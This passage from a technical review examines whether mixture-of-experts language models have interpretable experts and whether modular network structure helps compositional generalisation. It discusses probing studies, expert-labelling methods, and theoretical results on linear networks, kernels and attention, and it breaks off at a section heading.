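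Balancing can also work against experts for broad topics. If a training batch is mostly medical text, the router has to spread medical tokens over all the experts to use them evenly. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives this as one reason to expect experts with mixed roles, and Wang and colleagues cite a study in which balancing over small batches removed specialisation altogether. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer model can give each factual task, such as matching cities with countries, its own expert. In its experiments on synthetic data, however, experts matched tasks much more clearly when the training objective directly rewarded this.

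### Single neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues tested whether sparse routing makes individual neurons easier to read. Neurons in a dense layer serve every token, while an expert's neurons serve only some, so there may be less pressure towards superposition. The researchers compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, which covered parts of speech, code, the typesetting language LaTeX and simple features of text such as capital letters. For each concept, such as "this token is in a denominator", they took these steps:

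1. They collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept.
2. For each expert, they kept only the tokens that the router had sent to it. Dense layers kept all the tokens.
3. They picked the $k$ neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without the concept, for values of $k$ from 1 to 64.
4. They trained a probe on those neurons and tested it on a quarter of the tokens, which they had held out.
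5. They reported the score of the best layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, of the best expert.

If one neuron identifies a concept nearly as well as 64 do, that neuron is dedicated to the concept. Experts outscored dense layers in all four categories, and their lead was largest with a single neuron ($k = 1$), where they often came close to their best score. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about the same total number of weights and seven times as many active per token. Models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time tended to have neurons that matched single concepts more closely. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts at a time, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

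The design favours the experts, though. Suppose a neuron responds both to denominators and to authors' names. In a dense layer it is polysemantic. In an expert, the same neuron detects only denominators if the router sends authors' names elsewhere. This helps someone inspecting the whole model, but it is partly due to the router. The probe also ignores any denominators routed to other experts. Routing can also unbalance the sample. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept gets an $F_1$ of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample.

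Reporting the best expert also favors mixture-of-experts models, because they have more candidates to choose from. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts with about 4.7 million neurons in total, while Qwen3-4B, a dense model from the same family, has 36 layers with about 350,000 neurons in total. Matching the total number of weights doesn't remove the problem, since OLMoE has three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B. Extra candidates should help most when the probe can use only one neuron, and that is where the experts' lead was largest.

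Scores for single experts are also noisier because each expert is tested on fewer tokens. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving fewer than 80 for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. If the same test is used both to select the best expert and to report its score, choosing from more probes also inflates that score. For example, if every probe had a true score of 0.80 and independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 36 probes would score about 0.86 on average, and the best of 6,144 about 0.91.

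A fairer comparison would choose the expert on one sample and score it on another, and would give the dense layer the same filtered tokens. The conclusion may well hold, since Herbst and colleagues cite toy-model experiments that also found less superposition with sparser routing. But the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Labels for whole experts

If most of an expert's neurons are readable and it receives only related tokens, a short label might describe the whole expert. Herbst and colleagues tested this on every expert in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they found 20 passages in which its weighted output, $g_i \|E_i(x)\|$, was especially large, and had a language model write a one-sentence label from these describing what the expert does. They then gave a second language model the label, ten new passages that strongly activated the expert and ten that activated other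 experts, and had it pick out the passages that fitted the label.

Most labels got an $F_1$ above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. The labels describe narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and one in Qwen3 handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

Another test used sentences written to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. For instance, in "the elephant in the room", an expert labelled for idioms should act at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. On most such sentences, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. This is easier than it sounds, because OLMoE uses only eight of 64 experts per token and the rest contribute nothing. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80%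 of the time. If the router used all experts equally, it would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time, so these control sentences do not show that the experts are unusually selective.

The difference between the two sets of sentences shows that the labels help predict when the router will pick an expert, but it doesn't show what would happen without that expert. The test measured only direct contributions, and McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can partly make up for a missing layer.

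### Why similar tokens get similar experts

Wang and colleagues doubt that expert specialisation is a separate thing to explain. The router is linear, so the scores of two tokens differ by $R(x_i - x_j)$, and tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Their bound makes this precise:

$$\|R x_i - R x_j\| \le \|R\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x_i - x_j)\| + \|R(I - \Pi)(x_i - x_j)\|$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most, and $\|R\Pi\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference in those directions. The last term covers all other directions and is usually small. If the router stretches differences by at most a factor of 2, and two vectors are 0.1 apart in the main directions, each expert's scores for the two vectors can differ by at most about 0.2.

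The bound implies that similar vectors get similar scores, but the converse can fail. A router can ignore some differences between vectors, so very different vectors may get the same scores, and plots for five models show many such pairs. According to the paper's abstract, however, similar vectors are both necessary and sufficient for similar use of experts. Two vectors with nearly equal scores may also still be sent to different experts. If the experts on either side of the cut-off score 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny change can swap them.

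Experts may still be interpretable despite the bound. An ordinary neuron also starts by computing a linear function of a vector, and some neurons have a clear meaning. But the bound implies that explaining why the router picks an expert requires explaining the vectors the router receives, which is an unsolved problem in dense models too.

Wang and colleagues' examples pose a more serious problem for simple labels. In one experiment, they recorded which experts processed solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by many reasoning models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%. This was no higher than the overlap between solutions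 to different problems by the same model, and well below the overlap between repeated solutions to one problem by one model.

An overlap of 60% is hard to interpret on its own. If each set contained 26 of 32 experts picked at random, the expected overlap would be about 68%, and with 20 of 32 it would be about 45%. The comparison is more informative, and it is evidence against the idea that experts specialize in particular mathematical topics. It fits quite well with the idea that they do narrow linguistic jobs, because one model's solutions to two problems may share more phrasing and formatting than two models' solutions to the same problem.

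The other examples show that the experts a model uses can change when it starts to answer. In a model called Ling-mini, pairs of prompts used nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. During the answers, some pairs stayed similar and others diverged sharply, with no sign in the prompts of which would diverge. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts during reading. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers increased the prediction error on prompts by less than 10%, but did much more harm once the text included the model's answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these layers are preparing the standard opening of a response, which is the same for any prompt. A label based only on prompts could therefore miss much of what an expert does.

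### RouterInterp: explaining an expert by many features

Lasy and colleagues suggest why a single label may not fit an expert. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. They expect these topics to be unrelated, rather than related like anatomy and diseases, because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without much interference, just as features share neurons in superposition. They call this the superposed specialisation hypothesis.

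Their test uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, or feature, often responds to one recognisable thing. For each expert, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If the rival hypothesis were right and each expert handled one coherent domain, all 20 should fall into one group, while 20 random features would cover about 16.6 groups. The average was 11.3 groups in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE, so the experts are clearly mixed, though less than they would be by chance. The test is rather strict, since "anatomy" and "diseases" could land in separate groups even if an expert were purely medical.

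RouterInterp, their method for explaining an expert, measures how much each feature supports its selection. Let $s_i$ be the expert's score and $\tau_i$ the score it must beat to be among the chosen $k$. The margin is $m_i = s_i - \tau_i$, and the contribution of feature $f$ is approximately

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's strength and $d_f$ its direction. If the margin is 0.3 and a feature contributes 0.5, removing the feature would lower the margin to about −0.2, and the router would drop the expert. For each of the 45 most supportive features, a language model sees passages in which the feature is active and the router picks the expert, and others in which the feature is active but the router doesn't. It then writes one description of the expert. Another language model uses the description to predict the router's choices on new passages, 15% of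 which involve the expert.

| Basis for the prediction | $F_1$, gpt-oss-20b | $F_1$, OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Labels made by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| The 100 tokens the expert receives most often | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Labels that score above 0.8 in Herbst and colleagues' test score below 0.4 here, but the two scales are very different. In a test with equal numbers of positive and negative passages, always answering yes gives an $F_1$ of 0.67. On gpt-oss-20b, one version of RouterInterp averaged a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64, or roughly ten correct detections and 11 false alarms on 15 positive and 85 negative passages. On a balanced sample, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give an $F_1$ of about 0.72.

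The two studies also tested labels on different passages. Herbst and colleagues used passages where the expert's output was strongest, while Lasy and colleagues used any passage in which the router picked the expert. A label can fit the passages with the strongest output but not most of the others the expert handles. Herbst and colleagues report one such case. They labelled an OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 passages, but the expert also completed ordinary words such as "jungle". Every passage identified using the label was correct, but these were only 30% of the passages that should have been identified.

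On ordinary text, describing an expert by many unrelated features explains the router's choices better than describing it by one narrow job. But these explanations are far from reliable, since about half of their positive predictions on gpt-oss-20b are wrong. They also become less convenient as they get longer. One expert responds to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and a complete account of it would be a long list.

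### Experts small enough to read directly

Making the experts smaller might leave each with less to do. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained small language models with 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads a single direction $u_i$ of the token's vector and writes along a single direction $v_i$:

$$E_i(x) = v_i\, \phi(u_i \cdot x)$$

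where $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. An expert is therefore equivalent to a single neuron with its own place in the router. The router puts tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and picks the four experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

The researchers inspected the ten words that each expert's output most strongly promotes. About 15% of the 8,192 experts were clear specialists in one topic, such as European capitals or words for time. Another 8% turned one kind of thing into another, such as by adding endings to verbs, and 12% mostly absorbed very common tokens and stray symbols. The other 65% were moderately polysemantic. The construction ensures only that each expert writes in a single direction, which can still promote unrelated words, although the abstract describes the experts as "monosemantic by construction".

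Experts with clear specialties allowed fairly precise interventions. Shifting the router towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking an expert for places lowered the probability of place names by 23%, and rewriting its output direction lowered it by 46% without affecting control prompts. Blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" did almost nothing, because the router rarely used those experts on the test prompts.

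Steering towards time words alone raised their probability by 567%. The increase fell to 41% when the researchers also steered towards places in the same layer, but was still 513% when they instead added a number expert in a different layer. Steering also worked with an ordinary linear router, so the geometric design mainly makes useful experts easier to find. All these models have fewer than 85 million weights, and their experts are far smaller than those of commercial models.

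### Neurons, experts and routes

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing neurons with experts. An expert could contain one neuron that responds only to C directives and another that responds only to herbs. Herbst and colleagues' probes would then find readable neurons, while Lasy and colleagues would find an expert that does unrelated jobs. The two teams still disagree about the expert as a whole, because Herbst and colleagues regard it as having one narrow task.

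Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for broader domains at the level of neurons. For each of nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Across six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. Two random selections of the same size would share about 6%.

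Experts contained neurons for several domains, but not in equal proportions. For a given domain, 13% to 23% of the experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons that mattered only to it, and the router sent those experts more of that domain's tokens. Part of this link is built into the measure of a neuron's contribution, which includes the router's weight. When corrected for how often the router used each expert, the link weakened but remained in all six models. The label "mathematics expert" can therefore describe a tendency accurately but omit much of what the expert does. These results are also compatible with what *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls a "standing committee", a group of experts that the router uses in every domain.

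Ye and colleagues propose explaining a token's route through the experts instead. They split the token's vector into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that doesn't, $x = x_{\text{vis}} + x_{\text{blind}}$ with $R\,x_{\text{blind}} = 0$. The first part determines the current layer's choice of experts but poorly predicts the next layer's choice. Each layer therefore sorts tokens by something different, and a series of coarse choices can make a fine distinction. In gpt-oss-20b, they grouped tokens that shared a top expert in each of nine consecutive layers. Many groups contained tokens with a common meaning across languages, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents.

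However, nine choices among 32 experts allow about 35 trillion routes, and the sample had about 10 million tokens, so tokens that share a whole route are likely to be very similar whatever the experts do. Ye and colleagues' comparison supports this concern. When they grouped tokens by the part of the vector that cannot affect routing, at least 95% of the groups were interpretable too. But those groups mostly repeated one word, with 1.1 different tokens in every ten, against 4.3 when tokens were grouped by the part that can affect routing. Routing does seem to depend more on a word's function than on its identity. Still, nobody could list all the routes, which is a drawback when using them to inspect a model in practice.

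Expert boundaries can still help other inspection tools. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) gave each expert in one layer of Gemma 4 its own small dictionary of features. These dictionaries accounted for 51.8% of the variation in the experts' outputs, compared with 48.1% for equally large dictionaries built without using the experts' identities and 38.7% for dictionaries assigned to experts at random. Part of the gain may come from geometry, since each expert can write to at most a quarter of the dimensions. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether people could understand the features.

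### Do these models handle new combinations better?

There is little evidence that using experts helps language models handle new combinations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (2024), but they compared mixture-of-experts models only with one another. They trained small Transformers with eight experts per layer on symbolic puzzles that each combined several of eight rules, and held out a quarter of the combinations. Using one expert per token always gave the worst accuracy on the new combinations. For puzzles that combined four or more rules, the best number of active experts rose roughly in line with the number of rules.

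Using more experts also increases the computation per token, so the gain may not come from combining specialised parts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that experts specialise in particular rules but did not test this. If the result holds more widely, it conflicts with readability, because Herbst and colleagues found the cleanest neurons in models that use the smallest share of their experts.

In a second experiment, Mixtral had to write short texts that combined several language skills. When the texts required four skills, Mixtral never earned full marks using its default of two experts, but it did 20% of the time using four or five. The reported error margins are consistent with one success in five attempts, so this is very weak evidence.

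Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones. Adding experts while keeping the number of active weights fixed steadily improved memorisation, but reasoning levelled off. They also proved that a model with experts of a certain width cannot solve some graph problems, however many experts it has, although a slightly wider dense model can solve them easily. Their standard language and mathematics benchmarks did not test held-out combinations, but the results give little reason to expect extra experts alone to help with such combinations.

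Research on robots comes closer to testing readability and recombination together. Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs*, added 16 experts to a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Some experts developed recognisable skills, such as grasping thin handles or releasing an object and moving away, and the model reused them across tasks. However, it succeeded only about as often as a dense version, and the router failed to combine the skills in new ways. Choosing experts by hand worked better in a few examples, though the study did not measure how often this succeeded. In one example, the gripper had moved past an object, and it grasped the object after the grasping expert was selected again. These examples show a person using a readable part of the model to correct a failure.

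*Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a way to adapt the routing without human help. The researchers froze the experts and retrained only the router and a component that predicts the required skill (about 3.4% of the weights) on tasks that paired familiar verbs and nouns in new ways. The system still needed one to ten demonstrations of each new task. In both robot systems, the skills were reusable, but choosing the right one in a new situation took human help or further training. Mittal and colleagues' small networks had the same weakness, since they did best when the researchers supplied the routing.

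## Theory: when structure makes a network handle new combinations

In many of the experiments so far, modules helped when researchers supplied the right division of the task, and helped much less when the networks had to learn it during training. Several mathematical results explain part of this pattern. They describe simplified networks whose behaviour can be calculated exactly, so the conclusions depend heavily on the simplifications.

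### Separate modules in a linear network

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) studies linear networks with one hidden layer, $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their training has an exact solution.

Jarvis and colleagues use tasks that describe each object by its features and by its own label. In a small example, three features (size, shape and colour) each take the value 1 or −1, which gives $2^3 = 8$ objects. The input also has one label for each object, which equals $r$ if that object is present and 0 otherwise. The network must output both the features and the label. It can infer an object's colour from the colour input, which works for any object, or from the label, which works only for objects it has already seen. They count the learned mapping as systematic only if the output features depend only on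 the input features, and the output labels only on the input labels.

A network can learn a systematic mapping from fewer examples. The features have rank 3, so three linearly independent objects determine the whole mapping from features to features. Three objects picked at random are enough 57% of the time, four 91% of the time, and five always. With the labels included, the rank is 8, and the network has to be trained on every object.

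During training, the mapping splits into patterns that grow independently. The strength of each pattern at time $t$ is

$$\pi(t) = \frac{\lambda/\delta}{1 - \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\delta \pi_0}\right)e^{-2\lambda t/\tau}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the data link the pattern's input to its output, $\delta$ is how much the input varies along the pattern, $\pi_0$ is the pattern's starting strength and $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. The strength rises along an S-shaped curve to $\lambda/\delta$, and patterns with a larger $\lambda$ grow faster. With $r = 2$, $\lambda$ is 1.5 for patterns that involve features and 0.5 for those that involve only labels, so the network learns the patterns with features three times as fast.

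However, the fast patterns also contain labels, because an object's colour can be inferred from its label. An undivided network therefore learns labels and colours together. Jarvis and colleagues prove that such a network never learns a systematic mapping on any task in this family, although its weights could represent one.

The same mathematics shows how much harm this does, though the figures here are not from the paper. With $r = 2$ and all eight objects in the training data, two thirds of the colour answer comes from the colour input and one third from the label. If training covers only four objects, chosen so that their features are uncorrelated, the label supplies half of the answer. A new object's label was never active in training, so it supplies nothing, and the network outputs 0.5 where the right answer is 1. If only the sign matters, the network still gets every new object right,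 even though it fails the test for a systematic mapping.

Two modules solve the problem if one receives and outputs only features while the other receives and outputs only labels. Separating only the outputs is not enough, because the feature module still receives the labels. In the linear case, this partial separation changes how the network learns but not its final answers. The feature module also stops being systematic if it handles any of the labels.

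Jarvis and colleagues also tested an ordinary convolutional network on pictures of three handwritten digits. It had to name each digit and identify the whole number, from 0 to 999, as a single item. A network with separate paths for the two tasks identified digits almost perfectly in new pictures, while an undivided network did clearly worse. Both paths received the whole picture, so only the outputs were separate. The linear theory predicts no difference in the final answers here, so the improvement probably comes from the nonlinear layers, which the theory leaves out. The theory also doesn't explain how a network could learn the right division without being given it.

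### How many examples a network needs

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calculates how the amount of training data needed depends on $m$, the number of independent inputs. The theory treats a network's internal features as random numbers and its output as a linear function of its weights, which is a common approximation for very wide networks. It also assumes, in line with earlier work, that a typical function of $m$ inputs has about $\Omega^{2m}$ free parameters. Fitting the theory to networks that had learned sums of sine waves gave $\Omega = 1.57$. A function of five inputs then has about $1.57^{10} \approx 91$ free parameters, and a function of ten inputs about $1.57^{20} \approx 8{,}300$.

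In their modular tasks, the answer is a sum of simpler functions, each of which depends on only $b$ combinations of the inputs:

$$y(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j(U_j^\top x)$$

The matrix $U_j$ picks out the combinations that module $j$ receives. If each module receives one combination, $b$ is 1 whether the task has five inputs or ten.

For a network with $p$ adjustable parameters, a single output and $n$ training examples, where $n$ is larger than $p + 1$, the expected errors simplify to

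$$\text{undivided: } c\,(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-m}}\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1} \qquad\quad \text{modular: } c\,(p+1)^{-\Omega^{-b}}\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

For the undivided network, $c$ is the error from always answering zero. The power of $p+1$ accounts for the part of the target that the network has too few parameters to represent. That part also acts like noise in the training data and distorts the learned weights. The fraction accounts for this distortion and approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

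The undivided formula implies even larger requirements than the parameter counts suggest. For the error to be half that of always answering zero, $p$ must be at least $2^{\Omega^m} - 1$, and the network needs more examples than that. This minimum is about 740 for five inputs and about $2 \times 10^{27}$ for ten. If $n$ is smaller than $p$, the network still needs more than half as many examples as parameters. With $b = 1$, the corresponding minimum is about 2.

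The paper concludes that the amount of data a modular network needs is independent of $m$. This claim is slightly too strong, because the proof assumes that $p$ is larger than $mb$, so the amount of data must still grow at least in proportion to $m$. That is still far slower than exponential growth, which Qian and colleagues also found when training had to discover the modules.

The theorem assumes that the network's modules have the same form as the task's. It also assumes that every module uses the same random features, so adding modules carries no penalty, and it leaves out the difficulty of training. That difficulty was considerable on the sine-wave task, where an ordinary modular network needed more examples than a non-modular one.

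Boopathy and colleagues overcame this by changing the starting point for training. For any choice of the $U_j$, they calculate the smallest weights that would fit the data. A wrong choice should need larger weights, so they adjust the $U_j$ to make the weights smaller, and only then train the whole network. In one test, the network had to classify six small photographs at once, in combinations of classes that were absent from training. The undivided network got 42.6% of the photographs right, the ordinary modular network 45.3%, and the modular network with the new starting point 49.9%. Guessing would give 10%. The method needs a measure of similarity designed for the kind of modules the task has, so the researchers still supplied part of the structure. Even then, harder tasks needed more data.

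### A factored representation can still give wrong sums

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, start from a representation that is already well organised, whereas the modules in the preceding results have to learn what to represent. In their theory, a network's internal representation stays fixed and training changes only the weights that map it to the output. They call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For example, a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square.

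The output of such a model is a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$. For inputs with two components, one can rewrite this as

$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

The last term is specific to each pair and lets the model fit any training data. But a new pair shares at most one component with any training example, so its last term is zero, and the model can only add a value for $z_1$ to a value for $z_2$. With more than two components, the model can also use any partial combination that appeared in training.

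This rules out some simple tasks. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model must give a pair of items a positive score if they belong to the same group and a negative score if they don't. If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all new, the scores for AC and DF must add up to a positive number and those for AF and DC to a negative one. But both totals equal $f_1(A) + f_1(D) + f_2(C) + f_2(F)$, so this is impossible. Training this kind of model on A equals B and B equals C therefore cannot reliably lead it to conclude that A equals C. It can learn an order, such as A > B > C, because each item can have its own value.

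Even on tasks that fit the formula, the model can go wrong. Take the addition of two numbers between −4 and 4, where every training pair contains at least one zero. Let $S$ be the share of the representation that belongs to each number on its own, which leaves $1 - 2S$ for the particular pair. With $S = 0.4$, the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and these use all the relevant parts of the representation in proportion to their shares. For $3 + 0$, the number 3 has twice the share of the pair, so it contributes 2 and the pair contributes 1. (The contributions of zero cancel out by symmetry.)

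| Sum | In training? | From the first number | From the second number | From the pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 0 | Yes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 + 4 | Yes | 0 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 3 + 4 | No | 2 | 2.67 | 0 | 4.67 |

The model gets every training example right but outputs 4.67 instead of 7, even though a suitable linear probe could read both numbers from its representation without error, including in new pairs. A readable, factored representation therefore doesn't guarantee correct generalisation. The undivided network that output 0.5 instead of 1 had the same problem, with object labels in place of pairs.

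Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In their family of addition tasks, the model multiplies every new sum by

$$\frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

where $p$ is now the number of values that appear with every partner in training. Raising $p$ from 1 to 3 changes the factor from 2/3 to 6/7, and the answer to $3 + 4$ from 4.67 to 6. The leak disappears only when $S = 0.5$ and the representation has no part for particular pairs. But such a model cannot fit training data that depend on particular pairs. In random networks with the common ReLU neurons, the share for the full combination approaches 100% as depth increases, which turns the network into a lookup table.

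Another failure comes from shortcuts. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features decides the answer. In the hardest version, training omits every case where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Answering 1 in the first context and 2 in the second is then right for two thirds of the training data but always wrong for the omitted cases. The models scored either 100% or 0% on those cases, depending on the shares in their representation.

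The theory leaves out changes to the representation during training, which could overcome these limits, so Lippl and Stachenfeld trained complete networks on image versions of both tasks. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision Transformers all gave compressed sums for new pairs, and larger training sets reduced the compression. All three also scored below chance on the hardest version of the context task but above chance on the easier versions. Neither residual connections nor attention prevented the failures, which depended heavily on the training data.

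### Undivided networks can learn simple programs

Other theorems are more favourable to undivided networks. Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021), in *One Network Fits All?*, proved that a wide network with one hidden layer can learn many unrelated tasks at once. Their basic result concerns smooth functions of a weighted sum of the inputs, $g(\beta \cdot x)$, where $x$ has length 1. If $g(y) = \sum_k a_k y^k$, the number of examples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ is of the order

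$$\frac{\big(\beta\,\tilde g'(\beta) + \tilde g(0)\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \tilde g(y) = \sum_k |a_k|\, y^k$$

Here $\beta$ is the length of the weight vector. For $g(y) = y^k$ and $\beta = 1$, the numerator is $k^2$, so higher powers need more data. The proof approximates the wide network by a model with a fixed measure of similarity, much as in Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory.

Agarwala and colleagues then show that sums, products and compositions of learnable functions are learnable too. This covers simple programs. Suppose a code $c$ selects one of several tasks $f_i$. A smooth function $I_i(c)$ can be close to 1 for the code of task $i$ and close to 0 for the others, so the whole program is

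$$g(c, x) = I_1(c) f_1(x) + \dots + I_k(c) f_k(x)$$

If the codes are well separated, the amount of data needed is a polynomial factor times the total for the separate tasks. More complicated codes require more data. A decision tree with $h$ yes-or-no questions about $d$ attributes needs about $d^h$ times the data for its separate tasks. With 20 attributes, that factor is 8,000 for three questions and 64 million for six. If a standard conjecture about learning from noisy data holds, a factor that grows roughly this way is unavoidable.

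An undivided network can therefore learn a modular task, but these guarantees apply only to test data from the same source as the training data. They don't cover combinations that never occur in that source. The theorems are compatible with Lippl and Stachenfeld's results, because one network can learn every task it has examples of and still fail on held-out combinations.

### What full attention cannot do exactly

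Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, gives an argument against attention in particular. A network receives a word such as "aab" and must draw a closed curve, in this case one that goes twice around one loop and once around another. Sargsyan states two requirements for a decoder $D$:

$$D(w_1 w_2) = D(w_1) \oplus D(w_2), \qquad D(w) = D(w') \ \text{ if } w \text{ and } w' \text{ have the same meaning}$$

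The symbol $\oplus$ means drawing one curve after the other. On the surface of a doughnut, "ab" and "ba" mean the same thing, because you can deform either curve into the other without leaving the surface.

The theorem holds that a decoder with ordinary softmax attention over the whole word cannot meet both requirements exactly. The argument runs as follows:

1. Softmax gives every position a positive weight, so the positions in $w_1$ receive some information from $w_2$.
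2. Replace $w_2$ with a different word $w_2'$ that has the same meaning. The network computes different keys for it, which changes the part of the output that belongs to $w_1$.
3. But the requirements imply that the output should stay the same, since $D(w_2) = D(w_2')$.

Step 2 needs the extra assumption that the information copied by attention affects the output. Without it, the theorem fails for a network whose output weights are all zero. That network has positive attention weights, but it draws the same motionless curve for every word and still meets both requirements. The computer-checked part of the proof shows that a decoder that mixes information across segments cannot be strictly compositional, but it does not cover the step from positive weights to mixing.

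The demand for exact equality is also very strict. Sargsyan's alternative design draws each segment with a separate network and joins the results. It meets the first requirement exactly, but its curves for "ab" and "ba" are not equal, though each can be deformed into the other. A stronger version of the theorem needs only the first requirement, so mixing still prevents exact separation.

A Transformer can still come very close. If a position outside the segment scores 20 points lower than one inside it, its attention weight is smaller by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. Ten such positions together get about 0.000002% of the attention. If the output is one of a finite set of codes, such a small leak changes it only when the decision margin is also tiny. A designer can also block attention between segments completely. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out compositional answers from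 a Transformer, but it also doesn't show that training will find suitable scores. Longer inputs also add more positions that can leak.

In the experiments, networks learned words of one or two letters and then drew words of up to ten. On two circles that meet at a point, the design with separate segments placed 100% of the segments of ten-letter words on the correct circle. The Transformer placed 14% correctly. A recurrent network without attention placed 11%, so attention is not the only possible cause of failure. The Transformer also placed only 33% of the segments of two-letter words correctly, although it had trained on words of that length. The successful design had one network for each letter and joined their outputs in order, so its structure already contained most of the solution.

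*What makes Models Compositional?* (Ram, Klinger and Gray, 2024) gives a more gradual measure of mixing. It defines an input token's influence as the sum of $c^{\text{length}}$ over every path from that token to the output, where $c$ limits how much one step can magnify a change. With eight tokens and $c = 2$, the maximum influence in a recurrent network is $2^7 = 128$, because the first token passes through seven steps. In a balanced tree, which combines tokens in pairs, it is only $2^3 = 8$. Full attention creates far more paths, and limiting attention to a few positions removes many of them.

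The difference between training error and error on new data is provably at most proportional to this influence. But the proof assumes that the learner is given the correct order of steps and that each intermediate result feeds only one later step, so it doesn't apply to Transformers. A large upper limit also doesn't imply a large error. The measure treats residual connections as part of a single step, so it can't show whether they help or harm. It does give one reason to prefer narrow interfaces, which leave fewer paths along which a change in one part can affect the rest.

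### Structure that nobody needs to read

The quantities in these theorems describe what each module receives, how many inputs it combines, how much of a representation belongs to particular pairs, and how many paths connect an input to the output. None of them measures whether a person can find, explain or change a computation. The most direct discussion of this issue in these papers is by Agarwala and colleagues, who suggest that modular networks may be easier to interpret and leave open whether undivided networks must contain identifiable parts.

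Single neurons in particular can become unreadable without any effect on generalisation. Take a linear network and rotate its hidden layer with a matrix $Q$:

$$(W_2 Q^\top)(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

A rotation can make each neuron mix several features, as in some of the networks that Saha and colleagues studied, without changing the network's answer to any input, familiar or new. Lippl and Stachenfeld's models also give the same answers, because a rotation leaves all similarities unchanged.

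The share $S$ comes closest to linking theory with inspection, because researchers can measure it in a trained network. Lippl and Stachenfeld did this in convolutional networks that received two handwritten digits. When the digits were further apart, $S$ was larger and the networks compressed new sums less, as the theory predicts. Someone who measured $S$ could therefore expect this kind of error before seeing any new pairs, but measuring it would not correct the error.

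## Using a network's internals to predict or prove its accuracy

Lippl and Stachenfeld could use the share $S$ to predict one kind of error. Other researchers have gone further and used a network's internals to predict its behaviour on new inputs, or to prove a minimum accuracy. These studies test the value of inspection more directly than most, because anyone can compare a prediction with what the network does.

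### Forecasting which rule a network will follow

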